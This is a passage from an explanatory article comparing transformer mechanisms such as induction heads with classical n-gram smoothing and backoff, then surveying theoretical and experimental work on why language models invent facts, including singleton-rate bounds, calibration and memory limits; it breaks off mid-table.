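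In a real prompt, positions where neither token matches also have a weight of 1 each. Forty of them would cut the probability of "water" from 50% to 16% at the lower setting and from 77% to 59% at the higher one, and the lost probability would go to whatever words happen to be in the prompt. This is the circuit's equivalent of drawing from the general vocabulary, and it has the same drawback.

Regrouping the formula shows that the circuit interpolates. A position that matches "camel drank" also matches "drank", "camel" and the empty context. If each position counts once towards every pattern it matches, the circuit averages the count estimates for contexts of two tokens, one token and none. In the example, the weights of these estimates are 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22 when e^β is 3, and 0.62, 0.35 and 0.03 when it is 10. This is Jelinek and Mercer's method, except that the circuit's weights depend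 on the counts in the prompt instead of being fitted on held-out text, and the weight of the two-token estimate falls to zero if the prompt contains no full match.

The other change is that the circuit also counts a match on the farther word alone, so an earlier "camel sipped water" would add to the weight of "water". Classical backoff drops the farthest word first, which is how a trigram model produces "the camel drank tea". The circuit can also give the two positions different values of β, but each value is the same whatever word is in that position, so this circuit can't give "camel" extra weight for being more informative than a word like "quickly".

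For one-token contexts, the algebra gives exactly MacKay and Peto's formula, where the number of imaginary observations, m, equals the number of earlier positions divided by e^β − 1. If β is fixed, m grows in proportion to the real counts as the prompt gets longer. The proportion borrowed from the shorter context then stays the same, although a longer prompt needs less borrowing. The best β therefore rises with the length of the prompt.

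As β becomes very large, the positions with the greatest overlap get all the weight. The circuit then uses full matches if there are any and half matches if there are none, which is how Katz's method selects a context. But it does not reproduce Katz's discounts, so if a context occurred only once, the continuation that followed it gets a probability of 1.

### Imaginary counts from the opening marker

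Many transformers place a special beginning-of-sequence marker before every prompt. In the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, this marker has a vector with equal entries for every token in the vocabulary, and its score κ doesn't depend on the prompt. Attention to the marker therefore adds the same amount to every token, just as additive smoothing does. If κ is kβ + ln(αV) and β is very large, the formula becomes add-α smoothing, with counts from the prompt. With five tokens in the vocabulary and α = 1, a token that followed the current context once, with no competitor, gets 2/6 instead of the 1 it would get from exact matching alone, and the other four get 1/6 each instead of 0.

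The imaginary counts matter most in short prompts. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), which studies transformers on similar artificial sequences, notes that as the context grows, these counts become negligible and predictions from plain bigram counts approach the best possible.

### Do trained transformers find this solution?

D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers, because a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Each training sequence came from a new random source with a vocabulary of five tokens, in which the next token depended on the previous two. There are 25 possible two-token contexts, so each occurs little more than once on average in a sequence of 32 tokens.

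They used two kinds of source. In the first, the next-token probabilities for each context were independent of those for every other context, and all possible sets of probabilities were equally likely. Half matches then carry no information, and add-one smoothing is the best possible method. In the second kind, contexts with the same last token had similar probabilities, so borrowing from half matches should help.

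The researchers compared three networks. The first was their circuit, with all its weights except β set by hand. The second had the same simplified design but learned all its weights. The third was an ordinary two-layer transformer with vectors of 64 numbers. Training ran for a million steps, with 32 sequences per step. The researchers scored the networks by KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

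On independent contexts, the hand-set circuit with β = 100 behaved like the plain count estimate and did badly on short sequences. When β depended on the sequence length, the circuit came close to the best possible prediction. The half matches it used were uninformative and helped only by pulling extreme estimates towards the middle. With the opening marker, the circuit did nearly as well as possible even at β = 100. Trained transformers matched these results both with and without the marker.

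On related contexts, all three networks did much better than every fixed version of add-α smoothing. The researchers ran this test at nine sequence lengths, from 32 to 1,024 tokens, with three training runs at each. The hand-set circuit had only two adjustable numbers, one β for each position in the context, but it matched the networks in which every weight was adjustable.

The attention patterns also agreed with the theory. In the trained networks, including the ordinary transformer, one first-layer head copied the previous token and another copied the token before that. The second layer divided its attention among full and partial matches. On related contexts, the networks that learned separate values of β gave more weight to a match on the nearer token, which suits a source where contexts with the same last token resemble each other.

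This is strong evidence about two-layer transformers with five-token vocabularies, but the proof doesn't cover deeper networks or natural text. The formula also counts every occurrence of a token, so it lacks Kneser and Ney's method of counting a token's different neighbours, which gave n-gram models their best results.

### Matching in pretrained models

Larger models also have heads that match more than one token of context. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, studied three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. They gave the models sequences that repeated the same few random tokens in several fixed orders. To predict the next token, a model had to work out which order was in use, and all three learned to do so within the prompt. When the researchers switched off the induction heads,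 the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest became much less accurate. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

Some of the induction heads, mostly in early layers, attended about equally to every token that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Others, in later layers, attended more to the token that had followed it in a context like the current one. This difference also appeared in ordinary English. One prompt mentioned San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then mentioned the Alamo again and stopped after "San". The later-layer heads attended more to "Antonio", and tests on 32 prompts gave the same general result.

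Saanum and colleagues then switched off a single head that copied information from one token to the next. An induction head in the following layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right context. In n-gram terms, it went from using a long context to a context of one token. This shows that the long match and the short match depend on separable parts, but it is not quite backoff, because the cause was damage to the network rather than a shortage of data. The experiment did not test whether attention follows the exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues derived.

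This kind of matching can depend heavily on a few heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing more than three of the strongest induction heads from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights effectively ended the model's ability to detect the patterns in the test. But much in-context learning involves something other than matching tokens. A prompt may give a few examples of a task, such as turning words into their opposites, and leave the model to apply it to a word that isn't in the examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested 19 language tasks and concluded that function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, are mainly responsible for this ability.

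*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) suggests that function-vector heads and induction heads matter for different tasks. Removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads when the models learned a task from examples. For predicting tokens late in a 4,096-token text, induction heads eventually became more important in the models with added or repeated layers. The analogy with n-gram counting therefore fits continuing a long document better than learning a new task.

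### Coin flips and imaginary counts

Pretrained models also behave as if they add imaginary counts to what is in the prompt. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several open models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads, and base models gave it a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. When the prompt listed the results of flips, the predictions moved towards the observed share of heads. Three flips made a large difference, but even 100 did not eliminate the error.

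Smoothing would produce this pattern, because it adds imaginary flips to the real counts. A model that starts out favouring heads has more imaginary heads than tails, and the real flips gradually outweigh the imaginary ones.

The match improved when Gupta and colleagues gave older flips less weight. They used sequences of 100 flips from a coin whose chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through, and found the rate of forgetting that best fitted each model. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, each flip kept about 88% of its weight every time a new one arrived, so a flip ten places back had about 28% of the weight of the latest. In the post-trained version, each flip kept 47% per step, so a flip three places back had about a tenth of the weight of the latest. Post-training also made older flips lose weight faster in Gemma 2, but more slowly in Mistral 7B. Classical smoothing has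 no such forgetting, since it counts every occurrence equally wherever it appears in the corpus.

The coin experiment also gives a reason not to assume that large models use the two-layer circuit. In that circuit, attention weights determine how much each observation counts. In the experiment, the model's behaviour looked like smoothing, but Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02 and −0.03) between the total attention a group of flips received and the quality of the model's estimate.

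### Could a transformer store an n-gram table?

A transformer might also store n-gram statistics from its training corpus, most literally by encoding an n-gram table in its weights. In *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model exactly. Their constructions use either n−1 heads or n−1 layers, each of which picks out one of the preceding n−1 tokens. The proof uses attention that can ignore a token completely, which the standard softmax can't do.

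Learning such a table from examples is harder. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) generated random n-gram models, trained transformers on 50,000 strings from each, and compared the transformers with smoothed counts, again using KL divergence (lower is better). Some of these n-gram models gave each context arbitrary next-token probabilities. For those with n = 6 and an alphabet of eight symbols, the best classical method scored about 3 and the best transformer about 67. With 16 symbols, the scores were 50 and 86.

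In the other kind, the probabilities came from vectors that represented the symbols, so similar contexts had similar continuations. Classical methods still did slightly better when n was 4. When n was 8, they scored from 26 to 68, depending on the size of the alphabet, while transformers scored from 10 to 17. Counting becomes less reliable as contexts get longer and rarer, but a transformer can use what it learned from similar contexts.

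Backoff can only shorten "the camel drank" to "drank", while a transformer can also treat it like "the horse drank". This usually helps in natural language, where similar words behave alike. It doesn't help with a table of arbitrary associations, where the transformers did far worse than simple counts.

### GPT-2 on an artificial language

How much a transformer borrows from other contexts should depend on how many examples of the current context it has been trained on. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (Kapatsinski, 2026) tested this by further training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on an invented language. Every string had three tokens: an opening token, then X or Y, then A or B. Ten opening tokens occurred only before X, and 100 occurred only before Y. The last token depended partly on the middle token and partly on the opening token. Each data set had 1,000 strings.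 The opening tokens were all new to GPT-2, and their frequencies followed Zipf's law.

A trigram model of this language would predict the next token from both the opening token and the X or Y that follows it, and would fall back on X or Y alone when the opening token was too rare. Kapatsinski compared GPT-2 with hierarchical regression, a statistical method that makes this shift gradually. It estimates each context's probabilities by combining that context's own data with the average for its group, which here is all contexts ending in X or all those ending in Y. The group average gets more weight when the context is rare and when the contexts in the group behave alike.

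After one pass through the data, GPT-2's predictions depended only on X or Y, like those of a bigram model. By the 20th pass, GPT-2 distinguished the individual opening tokens. In between, its predictions for rare contexts stayed closer to the group average than its predictions for common ones, as smoothing requires. It also relied less on this average when the contexts in a group differed more from one another, and more when the group contained many distinct contexts. Regression showed the same effects.

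The resemblance depended on the amount of training. Context frequency had the most influence around the 11th pass, when its effect was nearly twice as strong as in regression. GPT-2's predictions were also closest then to the true probabilities that Kapatsinski had used to generate the language. Both the influence of frequency and the accuracy of the predictions then declined. By the 40th pass, the effect of frequency was no longer statistically significant, though the group average still had some influence after 50 passes. Late in training, GPT-2 mostly reproduced the proportions it had observed, even for contexts with very few examples, as an n-gram model does when its discount is too small. Regression generally remained closer to the true probabilities than GPT-2.

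Whether the frequency effect fades depends partly on how one measures it. The effect did not diminish when Kapatsinski measured predictions in log odds, which stretch out differences near 0 and 1, and included contexts always followed by the same token. The worsening fit to the true probabilities is therefore the better evidence that GPT-2 came to borrow too little.

Kapatsinski suspects that large models also come to rely too heavily on rare contexts, even though developers usually train them on most of their text only once. For this simple language, Kapatsinski argues, generating more strings would be equivalent to repeating the old ones. But results from an artificial language alone can't show that large models behave this way. Natural language has many more sources of similarity between contexts, and its continuations may be more predictable once the context is long.

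### N-gram rules chosen in hindsight

Another approach is to measure how often n-gram statistics agree with a transformer on ordinary text. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Nguyen then compared the transformer's next-token probabilities with those of a large set of rules based on counts in the training stories, for every prediction on 100 new stories (about 22,000 tokens in all).

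Each rule used up to seven preceding tokens and either kept each one, dropped it, or replaced it with a wildcard that any token could match. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed those exact words, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". With seven tokens, this produces 378 different rules. For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both gave the highest probability to the same token.

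| Rules available, with up to seven tokens of context | Same top choice as the transformer |
|---|---|
| Stupid backoff (the longest match in the training text) | 56.7% |
| The last one to seven tokens, whichever number fits best | 65.6% |
| Any of the seven tokens kept or dropped, whichever choice fits best | 71.1% |
| Tokens kept, dropped or replaced with wildcards | 78.0% |

Nguyen selected each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, so the 78% figure doesn't establish that the transformer is largely an n-gram model. With 378 rules, there are many chances for one to match. Suppose that after "the camel drank", the rule that keeps "drank" predicts "tea" and the rule that keeps "camel" predicts "water". The method records an agreement whether the transformer predicts "tea" or "water", so the agreement doesn't explain why the transformer chose one word over the other.

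Nguyen says explicitly that the rules describe predictions but do not explain them. An explanation would have to specify in advance which rule applies to which context. Stupid backoff does so by always using the longest match, but its predictions agreed with the transformer's only 56.7% of the time. Choosing the context length in hindsight, without adding new kinds of rule, raised agreement by nine percentage points. So the transformer's top choices sometimes agreed with a shorter context when a longer one was available. Smoothing would produce this, but so would chance, with so many lengths to choose from.

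Some of Nguyen's other results are less open to this objection. Five transformers trained on the same stories in different orders agreed closely on some contexts and disagreed on others. Where they agreed, an n-gram rule usually fitted their predictions well, even for contexts that were rare in training, and that rule often used a shorter context. A larger model, with 1.4 billion weights, did worse when it trained on the stories too many times. Its predictions became worse even when it received only the last few tokens of a training text. Nguyen interprets this as the model using its capacity to memorize long contexts and losing the statistics of shorter ones, which it needs for new text.

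The best rule agreed with the transformer's top choice 68% of the time on Wikipedia and up to 79% on TinyStories, under a slightly different measure of closeness. All the rules use counts from the training corpus only, so they leave out whatever the transformer learns from the prompt.

### From short contexts to long ones during training

In both Kapatsinski's language and Nguyen's stories, transformers started with short contexts and moved on to longer ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) looked for the same progression on a much larger scale in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 snapshots, taken at different stages of training, of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They compared each model's probabilities with n-gram probabilities, for n from 1 to 5, on tens of thousands of words in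 web sentences that were not in the training data.

The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then trigram probabilities, and so on. As the resemblance to longer n-grams grew, the resemblance to shorter ones declined. Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three quantities: the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to that of the preceding words. When word frequency had its greatest influence, the three together accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation. That share then fell, but after the earliest steps of training it never went below 50%.

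The same phases appeared in Mamba and RWKV, two designs that process text without a transformer's attention mechanism, so attention can't be the reason for the progression. The task of predicting text is a more likely reason, since short contexts occur more often and any network can learn from them sooner. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), which studies artificial sequences, suggests how this happens in transformers. It shows that the training signal almost vanishes at solutions equivalent to shorter n-gram models, so training slows there before it moves on to longer contexts.

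These correlations need careful interpretation, because two good predictors of English will agree whatever their methods. Both a 5-gram model and a transformer will give "the" a high probability after "at the end of". A more specific finding is that the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram figures would justify, even late in training. Smoothed n-gram models do the same when they fall back on overall word frequency, though the regression doesn't show that the networks do it for the same reason.

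The bias towards common words was weaker in larger models, and the three quantities together explained less of their predictions. The fit fell furthest in the largest models, as they were starting to outperform smaller ones on standard tests. Even these were base models with at most 12 billion weights. Deployed chatbots are generally much larger and have been through post-training, so n-gram statistics probably account for even less of their behaviour.

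## Do chatbots invent facts because many facts appear only once?

The share of word sequences that occur exactly once in a training text is a rough estimate of how much probability a model should reserve for unseen ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies the same estimate to facts. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a language model that predicts text well must generate false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The proof doesn't depend on the transformer's design, and it holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

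### Facts that follow no rule

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can't infer this if it wasn't in the training text. But a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, and so work out that 572 < 120,523 even if that pair never occurred in training. There is no statistical reason for a model to get such systematic facts wrong.

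Kalai and Vempala made the setting as favourable to the model as they could. There is a fixed set of plausible statements, each true or false. Every training document contains at most one of them, always a true one, and the documents are independent samples from a fixed distribution. The model generates documents without a prompt. If it produces falsehoods even here, errors in the training text can't be the only reason that chatbots do.

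The argument depends mainly on two assumptions about the unseen statements. The first is that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. This is reasonable for statements about what people ate for lunch, since for every meal someone ate there are countless meals they didn't. The second, called regularity, is that the training text contains no evidence about which unseen statements are true, so each is equally likely to be true.

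Suppose the training text consists of a million lunch reports, and 400,000 of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. By the Good–Turing formula, the next report has about a 0.4 chance of describing a lunch that is missing from the training text. A model that predicts new reports well must therefore give these missing lunches a total probability of about 0.4. But it can't distinguish the lunches that took place from those that didn't. If there are a million false lunches for every true one, nearly all of the 0.4 goes to lunches that never happened, and a model that generates reports freely will invent a lunch about 40% of the time.

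The bigram model in the "drank" example had the same problem with the 0.2 it reserved for new words.

The number of lunches mentioned only once indicates how many other lunches the training text missed altogether, and models make up lunches in place of the missing ones. The theorem doesn't mean that models get the once-mentioned facts wrong. A model might reproduce all 400,000 of those lunches perfectly.

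### What counts as predicting well

The argument needs only a weak kind of accuracy, calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. To apply the idea to a language model, Kalai and Vempala put all the statements to which the model gives about the same probability into one group. The model is calibrated if, for every group, its total probability equals the real one. If p is the real distribution over statements and g is the model's, then

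miscalibration = ½ × Σ |p(B) ÷ |B| − g(y)|

where the sum runs over every statement y, B is the group that contains y, and |B| is the number of statements in that group. The result lies between 0 (perfect calibration) and 1.

A program that only repeats documents from its training text never states a falsehood in this setting, but it is badly calibrated. It gives zero probability to every unseen lunch, although those lunches have a total probability of 0.4, so its miscalibration is at least about 0.4. At the other extreme, a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability is perfectly calibrated, but almost everything it generates is false.

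With these definitions, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents. In the lunch example, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model invents lunches at least 39% of the time. Kalai and Vempala also showed that some nearly calibrated models hallucinate no more often than the singleton share, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum.

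### Why this did little harm in n-gram models

Trigram models are calibrated too, at least for single tokens, but Kalai and Vempala write that hallucination was not a major problem with them because they mostly generate gibberish. Calibration for tokens also differs from calibration for statements, since the same fact can be worded in many ways.

How n-gram models were used mattered at least as much. In a speech recogniser, giving probability to false statements about someone's lunch does no harm, because the recording narrows the choice of words. Similarly, a phone keyboard can usefully suggest both "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna", because the person typing knows which one is true.

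Smoothing sets aside some probability for new sentences. When a program has no recording or typist to settle which sentence is right, that probability becomes the rate at which it makes things up. This is a real counterpart to n-gram smoothing, but it causes chatbots to invent facts, whereas smoothing solved a problem for n-gram engineers.

### Questions, and the option of not answering

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to chatbots, which are asked questions and can decline to answer. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The preprint opens with a test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion weights, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts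 it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their first result connects generating text with judging it. Any language model can double as a test of whether a response is valid: accept the response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and reject it otherwise. Now try this test on a mixture that is half valid responses from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. Without prompts, the relationship is

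error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate of the test − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's total probability for the responses that pass the test and their real total.

The 2 arises because each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model generates any error that passes the test with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Valid responses that fail the test may be common in real text, but the model gives each of them very little probability. If the model is calibrated, its total probability for everything that fails the test must still match the total in real text, so errors that fail the test must make up the difference.

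Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns that a classifier can learn, but they do invent birthdays because no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones.

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derived a bound that resembles the 2024 theorem. They assume that each question has one correct answer, which chance picked from the possible answers independently of every other question. The training text consists of questions with responses, and each response is either the correct answer or "I don't know", which also counts as valid. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. If sr is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples N, then with a probability of at least 99%

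error rate ≥ sr − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

For birthdays in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005. If 20% of the training examples are singletons and the model is calibrated, so that δ is zero, only the term that depends on the amount of training text is still unknown.

| Training examples | Correction for sample size | Lowest possible error rate |
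|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | no bound (the formula gives −2.22) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 |

The bound is negative for samples of fewer than about 330,000 examples, so the theorem gives no information about the accuracy of models trained on them. For large samples the bound is nearly exact, because the same theorem shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of about 0.201 or less with 100 million examples.

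These error rates are averages that weight each question by how often it comes up in the training text. Albert Einstein's birthday comes up often, and models seldom get it wrong. Most of the errors are about people whose birthdays never appear in the training text.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, since a calibrated model gives that response only about as often as the text does. A model that always says it doesn't know makes no errors, but its δ is large. If a model declined to answer the 20% of questions on which it would otherwise guess, δ would rise to about 0.2 and the bound would disappear.

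How far a real model satisfies the theorem's conditions therefore depends mostly on δ. Kalai and colleagues argue briefly that δ should be small in base models. They consider multiplying the probabilities of all the responses that pass the test by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. As the factor moves away from 1, the average loss initially changes at a rate equal to δ. If δ is not zero, a slight adjustment of this kind would improve the model's predictions, so training should remove most of δ.

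But this argument is about predictions on new text. A network trained repeatedly on the same text can keep lowering its training loss by reproducing that text, as GPT-2 did with Kapatsinski's invented language, and its calibration on new text may get worse.

Developers can also break calibration on purpose during post-training, and Kalai and colleagues say that a chatbot that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorem gives a reason for base models to invent facts, but it doesn't explain why chatbots still do so after post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that reward guessing.

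### Film records and bigram models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 theorem on bigram models, where they could control the facts, the training and the evaluation. The facts were records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They copied each record a random number of times, drawing the numbers from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few very large ones. They varied the share of singletons by changing the shape of the distribution. For each setting, they sampled 10,000 records, trained a bigram model on them and had it generate another 10,000.

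As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The models were also less well calibrated when singletons were common. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton share, so a hallucination rate of half the singleton share is compatible with it.

The experiment supports the predicted relationship, but it doesn't show that singletons cause the false records. A bigram model chooses the year based only on the genre, so it can give a drama the year of any other drama. If we write every training record twice, no singletons remain, but bigram probabilities are ratios of counts, so they don't change, and the model invents records exactly as often as before. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose proof assumes independent samples, because copies aren't independent. In these models, false records arise when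 the model joins pieces of different records. A high share of singletons probably goes with more false records because there are more different records to mix up.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated some models by adding one to the count of every adjacent pair in selected training records, which made the models overconfident about those records. With 5,000 training records, doing this to 312 of them halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and the effect was largest where singletons were common. When they did this to all the records, both miscalibration and hallucination returned to their starting levels, as expected from the argument about copying every record.

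They then tested neural networks, using 10,000 invented biographies with seven attributes each, such as hometown and employer. They further trained two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2 on samples of these biographies, with singleton shares from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on samples with fewer singletons made fewer false statements and learned faster.

Repetition had less uniform effects. In the smallest T5, repeating 5% of the training biographies ten times in the last third of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, for a sample in which 28% of the facts appeared only once. Repeating them at the start of training did not change the final rate. In GPT-2, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%, but late repetition increased it. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the models.

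The GPT-2 result is more relevant to chatbots because most of them share GPT-2's basic design, which reads text from left to right, while T5 processes its whole input before it starts to write. The result also shows a limit of the theorem. Miscalibration makes a lower hallucination rate possible but doesn't guarantee one, since a model can also become overconfident about false statements.

However, the small T5's rate of wrong answers to direct questions stopped falling after the intervention, while it kept falling in the model given no extra repetition. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may come to favour the repeated facts when it writes freely.

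### Does anything new have to be false?

Calibration is hard to measure for whole statements, and deployed chatbots may not be calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replaced calibration with a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training text. This rate is always positive for smoothed n-gram models and for any network that ends in a softmax.

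In this setting the training text is entirely true, so a model can produce a falsehood only by producing something new. Das and Srivastava proved that the converse almost always holds too. If K is the largest possible number of true statements, U is the number of unseen ones and ε (epsilon) is an acceptable chance of being wrong, then with a probability of at least 1 − ε

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K ÷ (ε × U))

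With 1,000 true statements, ten million unseen statements and ε = 1%, the factor in brackets is 0.99. At least 99% of the model's new statements will then be false, however much text it was trained on and whether or not it is calibrated.

The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from the regularity assumption. If a model has no information about which unseen statements are true, and almost none of them are, nearly every new statement it generates will be false. Beyond this, the result shows that giving up calibration helps only if the model also generates fewer new statements.

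Das and Srivastava first repeated the film experiment with n-gram models and found that the innovation rate exactly matched the hallucination rate. They then trained models with n from 2 to 7 on 2,350 short customer reviews, and the two rates again rose and fell together. But in this second experiment, human or AI judges labeled a generated text a hallucination if they thought it could not be a review. That measures whether the text makes sense rather than whether it is true, so the experiment provides little evidence about invented facts.

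Regularity describes birthdays well but most subjects poorly. A transformer can treat similar contexts alike, so its guesses about unseen facts are often better than chance. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the original assumptions, a model has almost no chance of discovering anything. In the paper's version, some unseen statements are serious candidates, each with a probability of being true somewhere between α and β. Among these, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods lies between α ÷ (1 − α) and β ÷ (1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each falsehood on average.

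Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. They checked the proposals against answers that became available only after the models' original training. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more correct discoveries. A high share of singletons is therefore a sign that a model will produce new statements, but how many of them are false depends on the subject.

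### Inventing references to real literature

According to the theorem, there is no statistical need for errors about facts that the training text repeats. Country capitals fit this prediction, since they appear often and models rarely get them wrong. Publications fit less well. Kalai and Vempala note that authors and publishers want attention, so even an uncited paper usually appears on a CV, on a university web page and in several indexes. Few publications should therefore appear only once, yet invented references are among the best-known chatbot failures. For example, some lawyers were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research that cited cases a chatbot had made up.

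Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which dates from 2001. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, all wrong, and dated them 2002, 2005 and 2007.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues reply that such cases don't contradict the theorem, because it gives only a minimum error rate. They suggest that the network may represent publications badly, and that a database of titles would be more reliable. The reply is logically sound, but it shows how little the theorem rules out. When a model errs more often than the singleton share requires, another cause can account for the difference. Only a calibrated model that erred less often than that would refute the theorem's account, and measuring calibration over all the ways of stating a fact may be impractical.

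Users also ask questions that differ from those in the training text, and Kalai and Vempala expect chatbots to hallucinate more when this happens. For example, a user may ask for a paper that supports an unusual claim when no such paper exists. A chatbot may often face such requests even if its training text covers real publications well.

### Limited memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on missing facts. In its setting, the network has seen every true statement and only has to tell true statements from false ones, but it has limited memory for the facts. The facts are random, so no rule can compress them, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber them.

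The network gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Training uses the logarithmic penalty that is standard for such estimates. Guo and Li proved that the best use of limited memory is to give all the facts the same high score. Most falsehoods then get a score of zero, but a share q of them gets exactly the same score as the facts. The size of q depends only on the memory available:

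bits of memory per fact = log₂(1 ÷ q)

With ten bits per fact, q is 1/1,024. A simple memory with one slot for each fact shows roughly why. The wording of a statement determines which slot to check, and each slot holds a ten-bit code computed from its fact, so a false statement will match the code by chance about once in 1,024 times. There are ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers, so if 10,000 of them were valid identification numbers, the network could not distinguish about ten billion invalid ones from the valid ones.

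The theorem shows that a network short of memory would waste memory by forgetting some facts or by giving doubtful statements a middling score. It also means that a stricter threshold can't filter out the false statements in q, because any threshold that excludes them excludes the facts too.

Guo and Li trained small two-layer transformers to distinguish a set of 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all other 15-letter strings. When the network had one weight per string in the set, some strings outside the set scored as high as those in it in every setting they plotted. They then trained Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion weights, on 10,000 identification numbers, either random or the ISBNs of real books. Qwen's scores required 14% to 22% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the same errors. Neither the structure in ISBNs nor Qwen's prior training moved the results closer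 to the minimum.

This account can explain errors about facts that appear many times, including errors in references, because a network stores what it learns about publications in the same limited memory as everything else. However, the experiments tested whether networks accept false statements and didn't require them to write any. Guo and Li's explanation also doesn't apply to a full n-gram table, which stores each count exactly, so a program can always look up whether a sequence occurred in training.

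### Do models know more about common facts?

Models answer questions about common subjects more accurately than questions about rare ones, as we would expect if rarity leads to invention. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that accuracy falls when the people, places or things in a question appear in few training documents. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) summarises that work and describes the relationship as causal.

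This supports the general idea but not the role of facts that appear only once. The theorem concerns facts with no training examples. A steady rise in accuracy from rare subjects to common ones could equally result from limited memory, or from slow learning of facts with few examples.

Zhang and colleagues asked whether n-gram counts could reveal which of a model's answers are false. They used the RedPajama models with three and seven billion weights because the training text is public. They indexed its 1.3 trillion tokens and counted how often the sequences of one to five tokens in each question occurred there. They also counted one- and two-token sequences from the model's answers, key phrases from the questions, and each whole answer.

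When the model had to answer from memory, the counts helped somewhat to predict whether it would be correct. In a random pair of one correctly answered question and one wrongly answered question, the correctly answered one has the higher count about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's own probabilities for its answers were better predictors on every data set. The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise false answers, using samples in which half the answers were false. The table shows the accuracy of a small decision tree for the larger model.

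| Questions | Probability of the answer | With raw counts | With n-gram probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
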